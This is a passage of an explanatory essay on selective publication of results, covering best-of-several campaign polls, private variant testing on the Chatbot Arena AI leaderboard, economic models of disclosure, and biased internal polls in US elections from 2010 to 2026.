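Weak candidates gain the most from publishing only their best polls. The average published lead differs by less than 2 points between a candidate who is 8.2 points behind and one who is tied, so a reader who sees only the published polls can hardly tell them apart. The campaigns clearly differ in how many polls they had to withhold, but the reader doesn't see that number.

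### Publishing the best of several

A campaign might instead commission a fixed number of polls, N, and publish whichever looks best. The average published result is then m + s·e(N), where e(N) is the expected value of the largest of N draws from the standard bell curve. If a single draw falls below x with probability F(x), the largest of N does so with probability F(x)^N, because all N draws must fall below x. The average of that distribution is e(N). For two polls it is 1/√π, or 0.56, and for larger numbers it is easiest to calculate by computer.

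The table applies this to a tied race with polls of 600 people. The last column gives the chance that the best poll shows a lead of at least 8 points, roughly the smallest lead that is statistically significant in a single poll of this size.

| Polls commissioned | e(N) | Average published lead | Chance of a lead of 8 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.3 points | 5% |
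| 4 | 1.03 | 4.2 points | 10% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6.3 points | 22% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 7.6 points | 40% |

The first few extra polls matter most. Going from one poll to four adds 4.2 points to the published figure on average, while going from ten to twenty adds only 1.3. Larger samples reduce the effect slowly, since halving the standard error takes four times as many interviews. Instead of four polls of 600, the campaign could run one poll of 2,400, with a standard error of about 2 points, but it would then have only one result to publish. Splitting the sample doesn't lose that precision, because the campaign can average the four polls privately and still publish the best.

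If a pollster reaches too few young voters every time, all its polls will be off by a similar amount, and choosing among them doesn't change that error. If opinion shifts between polls, or the campaign tries several question wordings, the results will spread further than 4.1 points and the best will be further above the average.

The margin of error published with the best poll applies to a poll chosen at random, so it doesn't account for the campaign choosing this one for its result.

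### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

AI companies can do the same thing with versions of a model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined this on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models that university researchers launched in 2023. The paper's team included several employees of Cohere, an AI company whose models compete in the ranking, and researchers at universities and research institutes.

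A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method, turns these votes into scores. It assumes that the gap between two models' scores determines how often one beats the other, so it can compare models that have never been paired, provided they have opponents in common. A model that is 100 points ahead should win about 64% of the time, and one that is 10 points ahead a little over 51%. Each score has a standard error, as a poll result does, because it comes from a limited number of votes. Singh and colleagues put it at roughly 347/√n points for n votes, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes.

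Companies may also enter unreleased models under codenames. Visitors vote on them as usual, but the operator, LMArena (now called Arena), gives the results only to the company and then removes the model. The company can also withdraw the model early. It therefore controls whether the results are published and can drop a model without telling the public, even though members of the public vote for free. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counted more than 300 of these pre-release tests alongside more than 400 public models.

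The operator's data releases leave out the private tests, so Singh and colleagues looked for them by asking the site's unnamed models who they were and who had trained them. They collected 5,864 match-ups this way between January and March 2025, about 150 a day. They attributed 27 private variants on the main ranking to Meta, in the months before it released Llama 4, and ten to Google. They attributed another 16 to Meta on a separate ranking for models that handle images. They found none from academic laboratories.

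Asking a model who made it is an imperfect test. Several of LMArena's own experimental systems answered that they were ChatGPT, and one of Meta's 27 variants was attributed to Meta from a single reply. Another 14 models could not be identified. Some of the counts could be too high or too low, but Meta's is so much larger than the others that a few mistakes would still leave it the largest. According to the abstract of the version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, the company with 27 variants then made one model public, in second place.

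### How large the gain is

Singh and colleagues first proved that the best of several scores is too high on average whenever the scores vary at all. Their argument is the one given above for polls, and it holds even if the scores don't follow a bell curve. The best of several scores is less likely than a single score to fall below any given value in the range, so its average is higher.

They then simulated a company whose variants had an average true score of 1,200. Testing 20 variants privately and keeping the best raised the expected score by about 50 points. By the best-of-N formula, that gain would require the measured scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points. A summary box in the same paper gives a gain of about 100 points from only ten variants, which would require a standard deviation of about 65 points. The two gains are inconsistent with a single simulation, and the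 appendix supports the 50-point gain.

In another simulation, a company with the weaker set of models overtook a stronger rival by testing several models and publishing the best, while the rival submitted only one. This matters more in a ranking than in a poll, because a company that moves up pushes another down.

They also tested the idea on the real site, using Cohere's models. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling the operator. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

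The first result is weaker than it looks. The published margins of error are about 21 points on each side. If these are ordinary 95% intervals, two identical models would typically score about 12 points apart, so a 17-point gap is not unusual. A company that chose the better of two such copies would gain about 6 points on average. The 38-point gap between the larger models is more than twice its standard error, so some of it probably reflects a real difference in how much visitors liked them, although it comes from only one pair.

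### The operator's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulation drew numbers from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen, so the size of the gain reflected their choice. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the dispute, makes the same objection. It reports a simulation of many identical submissions, which found negligible differences between their scores after testing 50 variants. LMArena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it would fall to zero as new votes came in.

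The formula roughly confirms this for identical variants, giving an expected gain of about 14 points for fifty variants with a standard error of 6.3 points. Singh and colleagues calculated 18, using an approximation that runs somewhat high. All of these figures are far below 50 or 100.

But companies usually test variants that differ, because they finish development with several candidates, each trained a little differently and better at different tasks. Singh and colleagues work through an example in which the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. They estimate that picking the best of 50 gains 56 points, while the exact formula gives about 47. They also point out that this gain does not disappear with more votes, since it comes mostly from real differences between the models.

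In their example, real differences account for about 91% of the variation in the measured scores (a variance of 400 out of 440). On average, then, about 43 of the 47 points are a real advantage of the chosen variant over the company's typical one, and about 4 are luck. New votes will remove the 4 points but not the 43, because visitors really do prefer that variant.

Most of the disagreement comes from the two sides measuring the gain from different starting points. Singh and colleagues compare the published score with the average of all the variants a company tried, while LMArena compares it with the true score of the listed variant. By LMArena's standard the error is small and temporary, and LMArena can reasonably argue that a good benchmark should help companies find their best models. It made a similar argument in a statement that The Decoder reported, saying it was "a positive thing"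 if testing helped models suit millions of people's preferences.

This is a good answer for someone who only wants to know which listed model visitors prefer, but it works less well for comparing companies. A company that tries 27 variants has a better chance of finding one that suits the voters than an equally capable company that tries one, and the ranking doesn't show how many each tried. The answer is also useful only if the best variant in the test is the one people can use. In April 2025, the listed version of Llama 4 Maverick turned out to be different from the publicly available one. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the operator's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the listed version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The operator said it would add the public version to the ranking and tighten its rules.

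Private testing also gives a company data. When Singh and colleagues ran three variants instead of one, their share of the site's questions rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. To test whether such data helps, they trained three versions of a small model. On a set of difficult questions taken from the site, the version trained without Arena data beat a rival model 23.5% of the time, and the version trained on 70% Arena data beat it 49.9% of the time. Scores on a general knowledge test did not improve. LMArena replied that the comparison with the rival model used a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI model as the judge, so it is weak evidence of how real visitors would vote. The objection is fair, though the researchers cite a 98.6% correlation between rankings on that set and rankings on the site.

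### Who knew, and what the rules are now

The two sides also disagreed about whether private testing was a secret policy. LMArena pointed out that it had published rules on unreleased models in March 2024. That April, Willison (2024) quoted a passage from them that allowed companies to test such models anonymously but did not mention testing several variants of one model. LMArena in effect conceded this omission by promising that future rules would "explicitly state" that every company could test several variants.

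The operator denied favoring large companies. It wrote that any company could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Some of those nine were an experiment by Singh and colleagues, who had not known that other companies were testing multiple variants until they asked the operator why visitors saw Cohere's models so rarely. An option open to every company can still mainly benefit those that know about it and have many variants to try.

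The operator's rules now openly permit the practice. LMArena (2025) had added the permission by September 2025, and Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) kept it in April 2026. The latest version, the undated *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets companies test several variants "subject to our system's constraints", receive the results privately and withdraw a model before its test is finished.

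Once Arena starts testing a model that is already public, nobody can pause or stop the test, and Arena publishes the score when it is complete. For unreleased models, the sponsor controls whether the score is released. LMArena's stated reason is that testing under codenames lets companies experiment and learn what to release.

Singh and colleagues had asked the operator to ban withdrawals, publish every variant's score permanently and limit each company to a fixed number of private variants, for example three at a time. The operator adopted none of these measures, but if a company tested a model anonymously before release, Arena now marks its score as preliminary until the public version has received enough new votes. In 2025 LMArena had proposed requiring 2,000 new votes, but only when a company had tested more than ten models at once. The present rule covers every anonymously tested model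 but doesn't specify how many votes are needed.

How well the label works depends on what happens to the old votes, which the rules don't specify. If the operator discards them, the luck in the original score disappears. If it keeps them, adding 3,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones would remove only about half of that luck, leaving about 7 points for a company with 50 identical variants.

Arena has also made it harder for companies to list one model and release another. A company can publish a score up to two weeks before a model's release, but only if it confirms in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena takes the model off the ranking until it has tested the public version.

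### Correcting for selection

A reader who knows how many polls a campaign commissioned can correct much of the distortion. Suppose the campaign publishes a poll of 600 people showing an 8-point lead and admits that it was the best of four. Choosing the best of four raises the published lead by an average of 4.2 points, so a fair estimate of the true lead is 3.8 points. This estimate is slightly more precise than a single poll picked at random, with a standard error of about 2.9 points instead of 4.1, because the reader knows that the other three polls showed smaller leads. Seeing all four would be better, since their average has a standard error of about 2 points.

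A published 8-point lead could mean anything from a comfortable lead to a near tie, depending on how many polls the sponsor commissioned. If it was the only poll, the best estimate of the lead is 8 points. If it was the most favorable of ten, the best estimate is 1.7 points, and if it was the most favorable of twenty, 0.4. Even complete tables for the published poll don't show how many others there were.

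When a campaign publishes only the polls that show its candidate ahead, the results are much easier to correct if readers know how many polls it withheld. Statisticians call the data "censored" when that number is known and "truncated" when it isn't. If readers know that a campaign withheld 21 of its 25 polls because they showed no lead, that alone suggests the candidate is about 4 points behind. If they have only the four published polls, the estimate depends on small differences in the polls' average, which chance can easily produce.

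Knowing how many variants were tested isn't enough to correct an AI ranking. If Meta's 27 variants had been identical and each had received 3,000 votes, a reader could subtract about 13 points from the best score. But the variants probably differed, so the reader would also need to know how much their scores varied, which only the withheld scores can show. Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score. Readers don't have an official count of the variants either. Outsiders arrived at 27 by spending three months asking unnamed models who had trained them, and the count covers only models that were on the site in early 2025.

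## What readers can infer when a result is not published

Readers may notice when a result is missing. If a phone maker advertises the camera, the screen and the price but never the battery life, a shopper may guess that the battery is poor. Economists showed in the early 1980s that, under certain conditions, such guesses are enough to make a seller reveal everything it knows. Commissioned research rarely meets those conditions, mainly because readers don't know which studies exist.

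### How silence can give a sponsor away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates the argument with a box that can hold up to 100 apples. Buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, and the seller may keep quiet but may not lie. If he says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with only three apples could truthfully have said "at least three". Likewise, "at least six" must mean exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Buyers assume the worst that the seller's words allow, so he does best to state the true number.

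The same reasoning applies to sponsors. Suppose that every sponsor has had its product tested, that the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that readers know both facts. Readers might begin by assuming that an unpublished score is average, or 50. Every sponsor that scored above 50 then gains by publishing. The scores still unpublished must lie between 0 and 50, so readers lower their estimate to 25, and sponsors that scored between 25 and 50 publish too. The estimate keeps halving, and the seventh is below 1. In the end, only a sponsor with the worst possible score has nothing to gain from publishing. Economists call this process unraveling.

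Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a more general version without going through rounds. His salesman holds several pieces of data and may report or conceal each one, but not falsify it. He can always report everything, so he never has to accept an estimate lower than his data justify. Rational buyers are also right on average across all salesmen, so if they underestimate nobody, they can't overestimate anybody either. They can therefore infer what the salesman knows from any report. Milgrom calls the buyers' attitude "extreme skepticism".

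In Grossman's model, a duty to disclose therefore adds nothing to a ban on lying, even when the seller is a monopolist with no repeat customers and so no reputation to protect. If commissioned research worked this way, readers could work out the results even if a contract let the sponsor veto publication.

Both proofs assume that readers know what the seller has information about. Milgrom states that his buyers can, in effect, check the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested a model in which buyers cannot verify how many pieces of data the seller has, but did not develop it.

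He did work out a milder case, in which the buyer knows how many pieces of data there are but can take in only a few. The salesman reports the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the weakest one reported. A reader who knows a published poll was the best of four can reason the same way.

### When readers don't know whether a result exists

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied company managers who hold information, such as an earnings forecast, whose release would move the share price without changing the company's future earnings. Investors cannot tell whether a silent manager is hiding a bad forecast or has no forecast. Managers therefore publish news above a certain cut-off and withhold anything worse.

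The cut-off is easy to calculate for the sponsors above. Let p be the share of sponsors that have no result, and assume that their products are no better or worse than the others. A sponsor with a result publishes if its score is above the cut-off c. Two groups stay silent. Sponsors without a result make up p of the total, and their true quality averages 50. Sponsors hiding a result make up (1 − p) · c/100 of the total, and their scores average c/2. Readers credit silence with the average quality of the two groups together. A sponsor whose score is exactly c must be indifferent between publishing and staying silent, so c equals that average:

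c = [50p + (1 − p) · (c/100) · (c/2)] / [p + (1 − p) · c/100]

This is a quadratic equation in c, and its positive solution is c = 100 · √p / (1 + √p).

If half the sponsors have no result, the cut-off for publishing is about 41. Out of 1,000 sponsors, 500 have nothing to publish and 207 are hiding scores below 41. The average quality of these 707 is 41, so readers are right to assume 41 when a sponsor publishes nothing, and no sponsor would gain by publishing a score it is hiding. If only a tenth of sponsors have no result, the cut-off falls to about 24.

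| Sponsors with no result | Cut-off, and what readers credit to silence | Silent sponsors that are hiding a result | Average published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 49 | 5% | 74 |
| 50% | 41 | 29% | 71 |
| 25% | 33 | 50% | 67 |
| 10% | 24 | 68% | 62 |
| 1% | 9 | 90% | 55 |

Because scores are spread evenly, the cut-off score is also the percentage of sponsors that withhold their results, among those that have them. Even if only one sponsor in a hundred has no result, 9% of the others can withhold theirs without readers being able to tell them apart from the one that has none.

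Readers in this model are right on average but misjudge individual sponsors. When half of sponsors have no result, readers assume a score of 41 for any sponsor that publishes nothing, even one hiding a 5. The products of sponsors with no result average 50, so these sponsors lose about 9 points on average, while sponsors hiding results gain about 21. A sponsor with no result therefore has good reason to want a public record of who has commissioned research.

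The main argument for making the existence of a study public is that a complete register lets readers distinguish sponsors who have no study from sponsors who are withholding one. Readers can again assume a score of 50 for sponsors with no study, and they can assume the worst about a registered study that isn't published, as Grossman's buyers do about an unlabeled box.

The maker of Synthroid tried to benefit from a missing study by telling the FDA that no proper long-term trial existed. The agency could reject this claim only because it knew about Dong's trial. Visitors to Chatbot Arena had no list of the private variants, so they could not tell which scores were missing or hold the omissions against anyone.

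### Innocent reasons for silence

Registering a study shows that it started, but not that it produced a usable result. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose product test is sometimes inconclusive. He announces high quality when he finds it and otherwise says nothing, so buyers cannot tell a bad result from an inconclusive one. A pollster may likewise abandon a survey because too few people answered, and a drug trial may stop because too few patients enroll.

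Suppose every study is registered but one in ten fails for innocent reasons, and the register doesn't show which. By Dye's formula, the cut-off below which sponsors withhold results is again 24, not zero. Sponsors have less room to hide poor results if the register also records whether each study finished and, if not, why it stopped. They have the most room when they can withdraw silently, as companies could in a pilot run by METR, because outsiders can't tell a company that withdrew from one that never took part.

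Readers should also allow for the harm a sponsor suffers by publishing. Suppose readers know that every sponsor has a result, but publishing one harms a sponsor as much as losing 5 points of reputation, perhaps because it would show rivals the company's plans. Sponsors scoring below 10 then stay silent, because a sponsor at 10 would end up with 5 whether it published or not. The cut-off is always twice the harm. A campaign may lose so much by publishing a message test that it would withhold even an excellent result, in which case readers can infer almost nothing about the result from its silence.

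Readers learn most from an unpublished result when the sponsor normally publishes. If a trade association has released a customer survey every spring for ten years and skips the eleventh, the results were probably bad, although the association may have run out of money. Readers can't draw the same inference when a campaign that never releases its polls withholds another one.

Outside news can later reveal that a sponsor withheld a result. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, extended Dye's model to cases where investors learn bad news about a company from another source. If the managers respond by publishing information showing that things are not as bad as investors feared, investors can conclude that the managers had been withholding it.

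With the numbers above, suppose that half the sponsors have no result and that readers learn from elsewhere that one silent sponsor's product scores at most 30. Its possible scores now run from 0 to 30, so the cut-off falls in proportion, from 41 to about 12, and a sponsor that was hiding a score of 25 now gains by publishing it. Similarly, after a newspaper poll shows its candidate 12 points behind, a campaign might release a poll in which she trails by only 5. If the published dates show that the interviews took place a month earlier, readers know that the campaign had withheld the result. If the campaign omits the dates, they can't tell whether it had withheld the poll or had just commissioned it.

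### How people actually treat silence

All these models assume that readers think carefully about what a sponsor has left out. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this assumption in a laboratory game. A sender holds private information and decides whether to reveal it, and a receiver then acts on that information or on the sender's silence. The researchers also asked both players what they expected of each other, to check whether a player who chose badly had reasoned badly or had not acted on his own beliefs.

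Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information, so unraveling was incomplete. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to respond, and those expectations were accurate on average. Receivers also acted in line with their beliefs, but many were not skeptical enough about withheld information. This happened when players did not get repeated feedback, which suggests that people can learn to be more skeptical if they repeatedly find out what was withheld.

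Readers of commissioned research rarely learn what was left unpublished. A doctor who trusts the published trials of a drug is not later sent a list of the unpublished ones, and most voters never find out what a campaign's other polls showed. These readers are closer to the players without feedback. They may do worse than those players, because a receiver in a two-person game can hardly overlook the sender's silence, but a newspaper reader may never think about missing polls. Some readers, such as regulators, professional forecasters and investors, may do better because they see many results over the years and have money or a reputation at stake.

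A few trusting readers are enough to make it worthwhile for sponsors to withhold poor results. Suppose a quarter of readers always credit a silent sponsor with 50, the rest reason perfectly, and the sponsor cares about the average opinion. Even if everyone knows that every sponsor has a result, sponsors scoring below 20 will withhold theirs. If half the readers are trusting, the cut-off rises to 33. Trusting readers also make Dye's problem worse. When a tenth of sponsors have no result, the cut-off is about 31 if a quarter of readers are trusting, compared with 24 if none are. A register alone won't make sponsors publish if many readers never look at it, which is an argument for also requiring sponsors to report their results.

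The record of antidepressant trials fits this pattern outside the laboratory. Doctors knew that drug companies ran trials, so they had reason to ask about missing ones, yet most of the unfavorable trials of the older drugs never reached a journal. Unlike the silent sponsors in Dye's model, these companies published many favorable trials, so a doctor reading them had no obvious gap to notice. The record doesn't measure what doctors believed, though, and some may have heavily discounted the published results.

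### Secret research and the case against forced disclosure

These calculations assume that a sponsor either has a result or doesn't, but sponsors also decide how much research to do. In *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results*, Henry (2009) models a sponsor whose readers can't see that decision. The sponsor runs a series of studies, can prove any result it chooses to publish, and wants readers to think well of the product. He finds that the sponsor is worse off when its research effort is hidden. It has to do more research than it would if readers could see how much it did, and in the main case it then publishes everything.

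A simple example shows why a sponsor is under pressure to run as many studies as readers expect. Suppose each study of a product either succeeds or fails, and readers at first consider every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. After N studies with k successes, their best estimate of the rate is (k + 1)/(N + 2). If readers expect eight studies and the sponsor runs and publishes all eight, it gets four successes on average, and the average estimate is 5/10, or 50%. If it runs and publishes only seven, it gets 3.5 successes on average. Skeptical readers assume that it is hiding a failure and still count eight studies, so the average estimate falls to 4.5/10, or 45%. The sponsor will therefore run all eight unless the last study costs more than those 5 percentage points are worth to it.

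If readers could see how many studies the sponsor ran, their estimate would average 50% whether it ran seven or eight, so it would have no reason to pay for the eighth. If persuading readers were its only purpose, it would have no reason to pay for the seventh either. The sponsor does extra research because readers are suspicious, and the public benefits from that research. Henry concludes that mandatory disclosure can leave society worse off because it removes the suspicion. The same reasoning applies to a register, since it shows readers how much research the sponsor did.

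The argument depends on skeptical readers. If they don't notice the eighth study is missing, the sponsor loses nothing by skipping it, and can also run extra studies and hide the failures. Henry identifies cases where sponsors withhold evidence and says mandatory disclosure becomes more attractive in them. Drug companies and AI developers have withheld results on a large scale, so a lot of commissioned research is closer to those cases than to his main one.

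Many sponsors would also do the research even if they had to disclose the results. A drug company needs trials to get its product approved, a campaign needs polls to decide where to spend its money, and an AI company tests variants to find the best one. A disclosure duty could still discourage some of this research, since a campaign might commission fewer polls if its opponent could read them, but we can't tell how much from the models here.

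The risk is greatest for studies that a sponsor commissions mainly to persuade outsiders. Flint might not have paid for Dong's trial if it had known it would have to publish whatever she found, and doctors might have waited even longer to learn that the cheaper versions were equivalent. But the trial helped doctors only once Flint stopped enforcing its veto.

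## Selective release of campaign and advocacy polls

Most election polls never reach the public. Askarinam notes that nearly every credible campaign for statewide or congressional office in the United States buys its own polls to choose messages and decide where to spend money. A campaign that publishes a poll usually expects publicity to help it more than secrecy would.

Campaigns release polls partly to influence donors. A poll that shows the candidate ahead reassures donors that their money won't be wasted, while one that shows a near tie can frighten them into giving more. Colin Moore, a political scientist at the University of Hawaii, told Blair in *Is Hawaiʻi Better Off Without Independent Political Polling?* (2026) that a favorable poll can also bring press attention, endorsements, volunteers and outside spending. Early on a Friday in June 2026, South Carolina's attorney general, Alan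 Wilson, released an internal poll that put him ahead 52–34 in the Republican runoff for governor. Later that day Donald Trump, who had already endorsed Wilson's rival, endorsed Wilson too, and Senator Tim Scott followed, according to The Downballot's *A veteran House Democrat has been pushed to the brink in Denver*. Every public poll also had Wilson well ahead, so the internal poll may have made no difference.

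Polls can also push a rival out of a race. Maine's governor, Janet Mills, left the Democratic Senate primary in late April 2026 because she lacked money. Washington Monthly (2026) calculated that she had trailed by an average of 33 points in the previous month's polls, most of which came from sources tied to her opponent's campaign. She was probably behind, but the true margin is unknown.

### The 2010 midterms

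Scot Reader (2010), writing for the Huffington Post, compared 136 internal polls of Senate and House races with the election results. Campaigns and parties had released the polls, whose interviews took place in the last 50 days before the 2010 midterms. If a firm had released several polls of the same race, he kept only the latest. The polls overstated the sponsor's margin by a mean of 4.5 points and a median of 5, and 70% of them showed the sponsor's candidate doing better than on election day.

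The 60 Democratic polls were too favorable to their own party by 8.3 points on average, and the 76 Republican polls by 1.5. Reader suggests that many Democratic incumbents in Republican-leaning districts lost ground in the last days, too late for their polls to show it. Such a swing would make the Democratic polls look more biased than they were and the Republican polls less biased.

A rough calculation can separate the two effects by assuming that both parties' polls favored their own side by the same amount and that the swing was the same in every race. The sponsors' bias is then the average of the two parties' figures, 4.9 points, and the swing is half the difference between them, 3.4 points. The same calculation gives a bias of about 5.4 points for House polls and 5 for Senate polls, although in the Senate the Republican polls were more biased (6.0 points against 3.9). For polls from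 the last 20 days, the bias is again about 5 points. The gap between the parties therefore probably reflects the election more than any difference in their pollsters' honesty.

At the time, the election forecaster Nate Silver subtracted 6 points from the sponsor's margin, treating a tied poll from a Democratic campaign as a 6-point Republican lead. Academic studies that Reader cites found a bias of 2 to 4 points. In 2024, Silver's *Why you should mostly ignore "internal polls"* put the bias at about 3 points for presidential campaigns and somewhat more for races lower on the ballot.

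These averages are a crude guide to any single poll. Two of the Republican firms in Reader's sample, OnMessage and Public Opinion Strategies, showed no clear bias. In Nevada that year, Senator Harry Reid's campaign shared its private polling with the columnist Jon Ralston, who decided that the campaign's sample matched the state's voters better than the public polls did. He used the numbers to inform his reporting but did not publish them. He was the only prominent journalist to predict Reid's victory, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Why political journalists shouldn't report on internal polling* (2015).

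### Choosing the best poll, or believing the wrong one

Selective release could produce a 5-point bias by itself. By the best-of-N formula, a campaign in a tied race that runs five polls of 600 people and publishes the best will show an average lead of 4.7 points. A campaign can also choose among results from a single poll. Pollsters often ask people several times whom they will vote for, before and after reading them messages about the candidates, and CJR describes campaigns giving reporters the most favorable answer. Silver says campaigns may also analyze the same interviews under several assumptions about who will vote.

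Private polls may also be too favorable before anyone chooses which to release. Silver argues that campaigns attract people who believe in their candidate, and that their pollsters dislike giving the boss bad news. This bias may not harm the campaign. If every state poll is 5 points too favorable to the candidate, the states still appear in the right order, and the campaign can send its advertising to the same places. To test messages, it only needs to know which one moves more voters.

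*The Internal Polls That Made Mitt Romney Think He'd Win*, published in The New Republic after the 2012 presidential election, reported the Romney campaign's final internal polls of six states, which an aide had provided. The polls were taken on the last weekend before the vote and had not been chosen for publication. They showed Romney 3.5 points ahead in New Hampshire, where he lost by 5.6; 2.5 ahead in Colorado, where he lost by 5.4; and tied in Iowa, where he lost by almost 6. The polls of Wisconsin, Pennsylvania and Minnesota were much closer to the results. Silver puts the average bias at almost 5 points.

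The campaign's pollster, Neil Newhouse, said his biggest mistake was expecting an older and whiter electorate than the one that voted. The New Republic doubts that this explains everything. Latinos were only 14% of Colorado's voters, too few to account for most of an 8-point miss, and New Hampshire and Iowa are both mostly white. The polls also showed a late surge that didn't exist, with Romney going from 3 points behind in New Hampshire on Thursday to 7 ahead on Sunday. One Democratic pollster suspected that only loyal partisans were still answering the phone by then, but Newhouse rejected this and suggested that Sunday interviews might be unreliable.

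Romney's campaign had no reason to deceive itself with these numbers. It acted on them, and Romney did not write a concession speech. Optimism and bad assumptions can therefore produce a bias as large as the one Reader measured, even without selective release.

Romney's campaign was probably not typical, though. Presidential polls that campaigns release are biased by about 3 points on average, and choosing the most favorable ones can only add to the private polls' bias. If private polls usually ran 5 points too favorable, the released ones would be biased by at least 5 points. Public polls also leaned towards Romney that year, though less, so part of his error was common to the whole industry. The six states shared a pollster and a set of assumptions, so they are closer to one observation than six. Newhouse also said his polls were much more accurate in most of the other swing states.

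Selective release and problems with the polls themselves could each account for a typical bias of 3 to 5 points, and both probably contribute. Measuring the share due to each would require the unreleased polls of many campaigns. The cause of a very large error is easier to identify. In June 2014, a released poll put Eric Cantor, the Republican majority leader in the House, 34 points ahead in his Virginia primary, and he lost by 11. With ordinary sample sizes, even the most favorable of twenty polls overstates a candidate's lead by less than 8 points on average, so something was badly wrong with the poll itself. An independent poll for the Daily Caller, a conservative news site, had him 11 points ahead, an error of 22 points, about half as large.

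### Michigan and the independent polls

Michigan's Democratic Senate primary of August 4, 2026, may have involved selective release of polls. Abdul El-Sayed, a progressive former health official, beat Haley Stevens, a moderate member of Congress, by one point. According to Washington Monthly's *Trust the Polls and Polling?* (2026), a series of internal polls had given him large leads when other spring polls showed a much closer race, and the press had begun to treat him as the favorite. Simon Rosenberg, a Democratic strategist quoted by The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, counted 18 Michigan polls in two months and traced 8 of them to El-Sayed's side.

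But the independent polls also wrongly pointed to an easy win for El-Sayed. Emerson College Polling's *John James Leads Perry Johnson in GOP Governor Primary* (2026) includes a survey of 700 likely Democratic voters, taken about a week before the vote, in which he led 54–39. He led by double digits in each of the last eight public polls, according to a New York Times article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Why polling chaos could create big problems for American politics* (2026).

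Washington Monthly suggests that the internal polls may have influenced the independent ones through herding. A pollster whose result is far from everyone else's may fear embarrassment and either leave it unpublished or change the turnout assumptions until it fits. If that happened in Michigan, the sponsored polls did further damage by distorting the independent polls that readers would have used to check them.

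The rival explanation is that Stevens's voters were less willing to take polls, or harder to reach. Adam Carlson of Zenith Research, who had polled for a political committee supporting El-Sayed, told the Washington Examiner that he tested this by weighting his survey to represent the most Stevens-friendly electorate he could. El-Sayed still led by double digits (*Why the polls got it so wrong in two major Democratic primaries*, 2026). The rural white voters without degrees who answered his survey liked El-Sayed much more than those who turned out did. Weighting can correct the number of such voters in a sample, but it can't correct this difference in their views.

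Courtney Kennedy of Ipsos, in PBS News Hour's *Why primary polls appear to be so inaccurate this year* (2026), blamed most of the pollsters' cheap method of texting people a link to a web survey. She said that the one Michigan poll with more rigorous telephone interviews had reached Stevens's supporters much better. Corwin Smidt, a political scientist at Michigan State University, blamed commercial voter files in WKAR's *Why polls got the Michigan Democratic Senate primary so wrong* (2026). He said that pollsters who trusted such data were modeling an electorate that Michigan had never had. One such file, he said, lists his wife, a Democratic voter, as a Republican and omits his mother.

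These explanations fit the evidence better than herding does. Herding by adjustment requires a pollster to start with a close race and weight it into a blowout, but Carlson's data showed a blowout under every weighting he tried. This is not conclusive, because he is only one pollster and has a reputation to defend. Pollsters can also herd by quietly dropping odd results, which no one can check without a list of abandoned polls. That would also be selective release, but by the pollster instead of a sponsor.

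One Michigan poll nearly went unpublished. In June, local pollster Steve Mitchell surveyed 409 likely voters and found El-Sayed with 42%, Stevens with 33% and State Senator Mallory McMorrow with 6%. Mitchell had often published through MIRS, a Michigan news service, and its editor sent the results to all three campaigns before the planned release. McMorrow's campaign objected, and MIRS decided not to run the poll. Mitchell said the campaign had put intense pressure on MIRS because it disliked the numbers. The editor told the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news service, that he was concerned about the method, since anyone with the survey's web link could answer it.

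Either version could be true, and a campaign that dislikes a result has a reason to look for real flaws in the method. But MIRS had not paid for the survey, so it could not stop Mitchell from publishing it himself, which he did. An account that claimed to speak for El-Sayed's campaign then promoted it as a "MIRS poll".

### Hawaii and the betting markets

No independent poll covered the primary in Hawaii's First Congressional District, held four days after Michigan's. Blair's employer, the news site Civil Beat, had stopped polling mostly because of the cost. For many primaries, internal polls are the only ones available, according to Ballotpedia (2025), an online election encyclopedia that includes them in its tables with the sponsor's name.

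*Generational challenge threatens Ed Case in Hawaii's under-the-radar primary* (Jewish Insider, 2026), published two days before the vote, reported two internal polls from Jarrett Keohokalole, the challenger to Representative Ed Case. An early July poll had Keohokalole 8 points behind, with 42% of voters undecided, and a July 24 poll had him 7 points ahead. As Bernie Moreno's campaign had done in Ohio, somebody revealed an old, weak poll to make a new one look like momentum. The article did not give the sample size, question wording or pollster's name for either poll.

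Traders on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on events, then made Keohokalole the favorite, with a 70% chance of winning. Washington Monthly could find no reason for the change other than the leaked polls. A price like this can reach more people than the poll behind it, since CNN shows Kalshi's odds on television under a commercial partnership. Sean Clegg, an adviser to California's governor, said in the New York Times article that poll numbers move the markets and that the markets influence how people vote.

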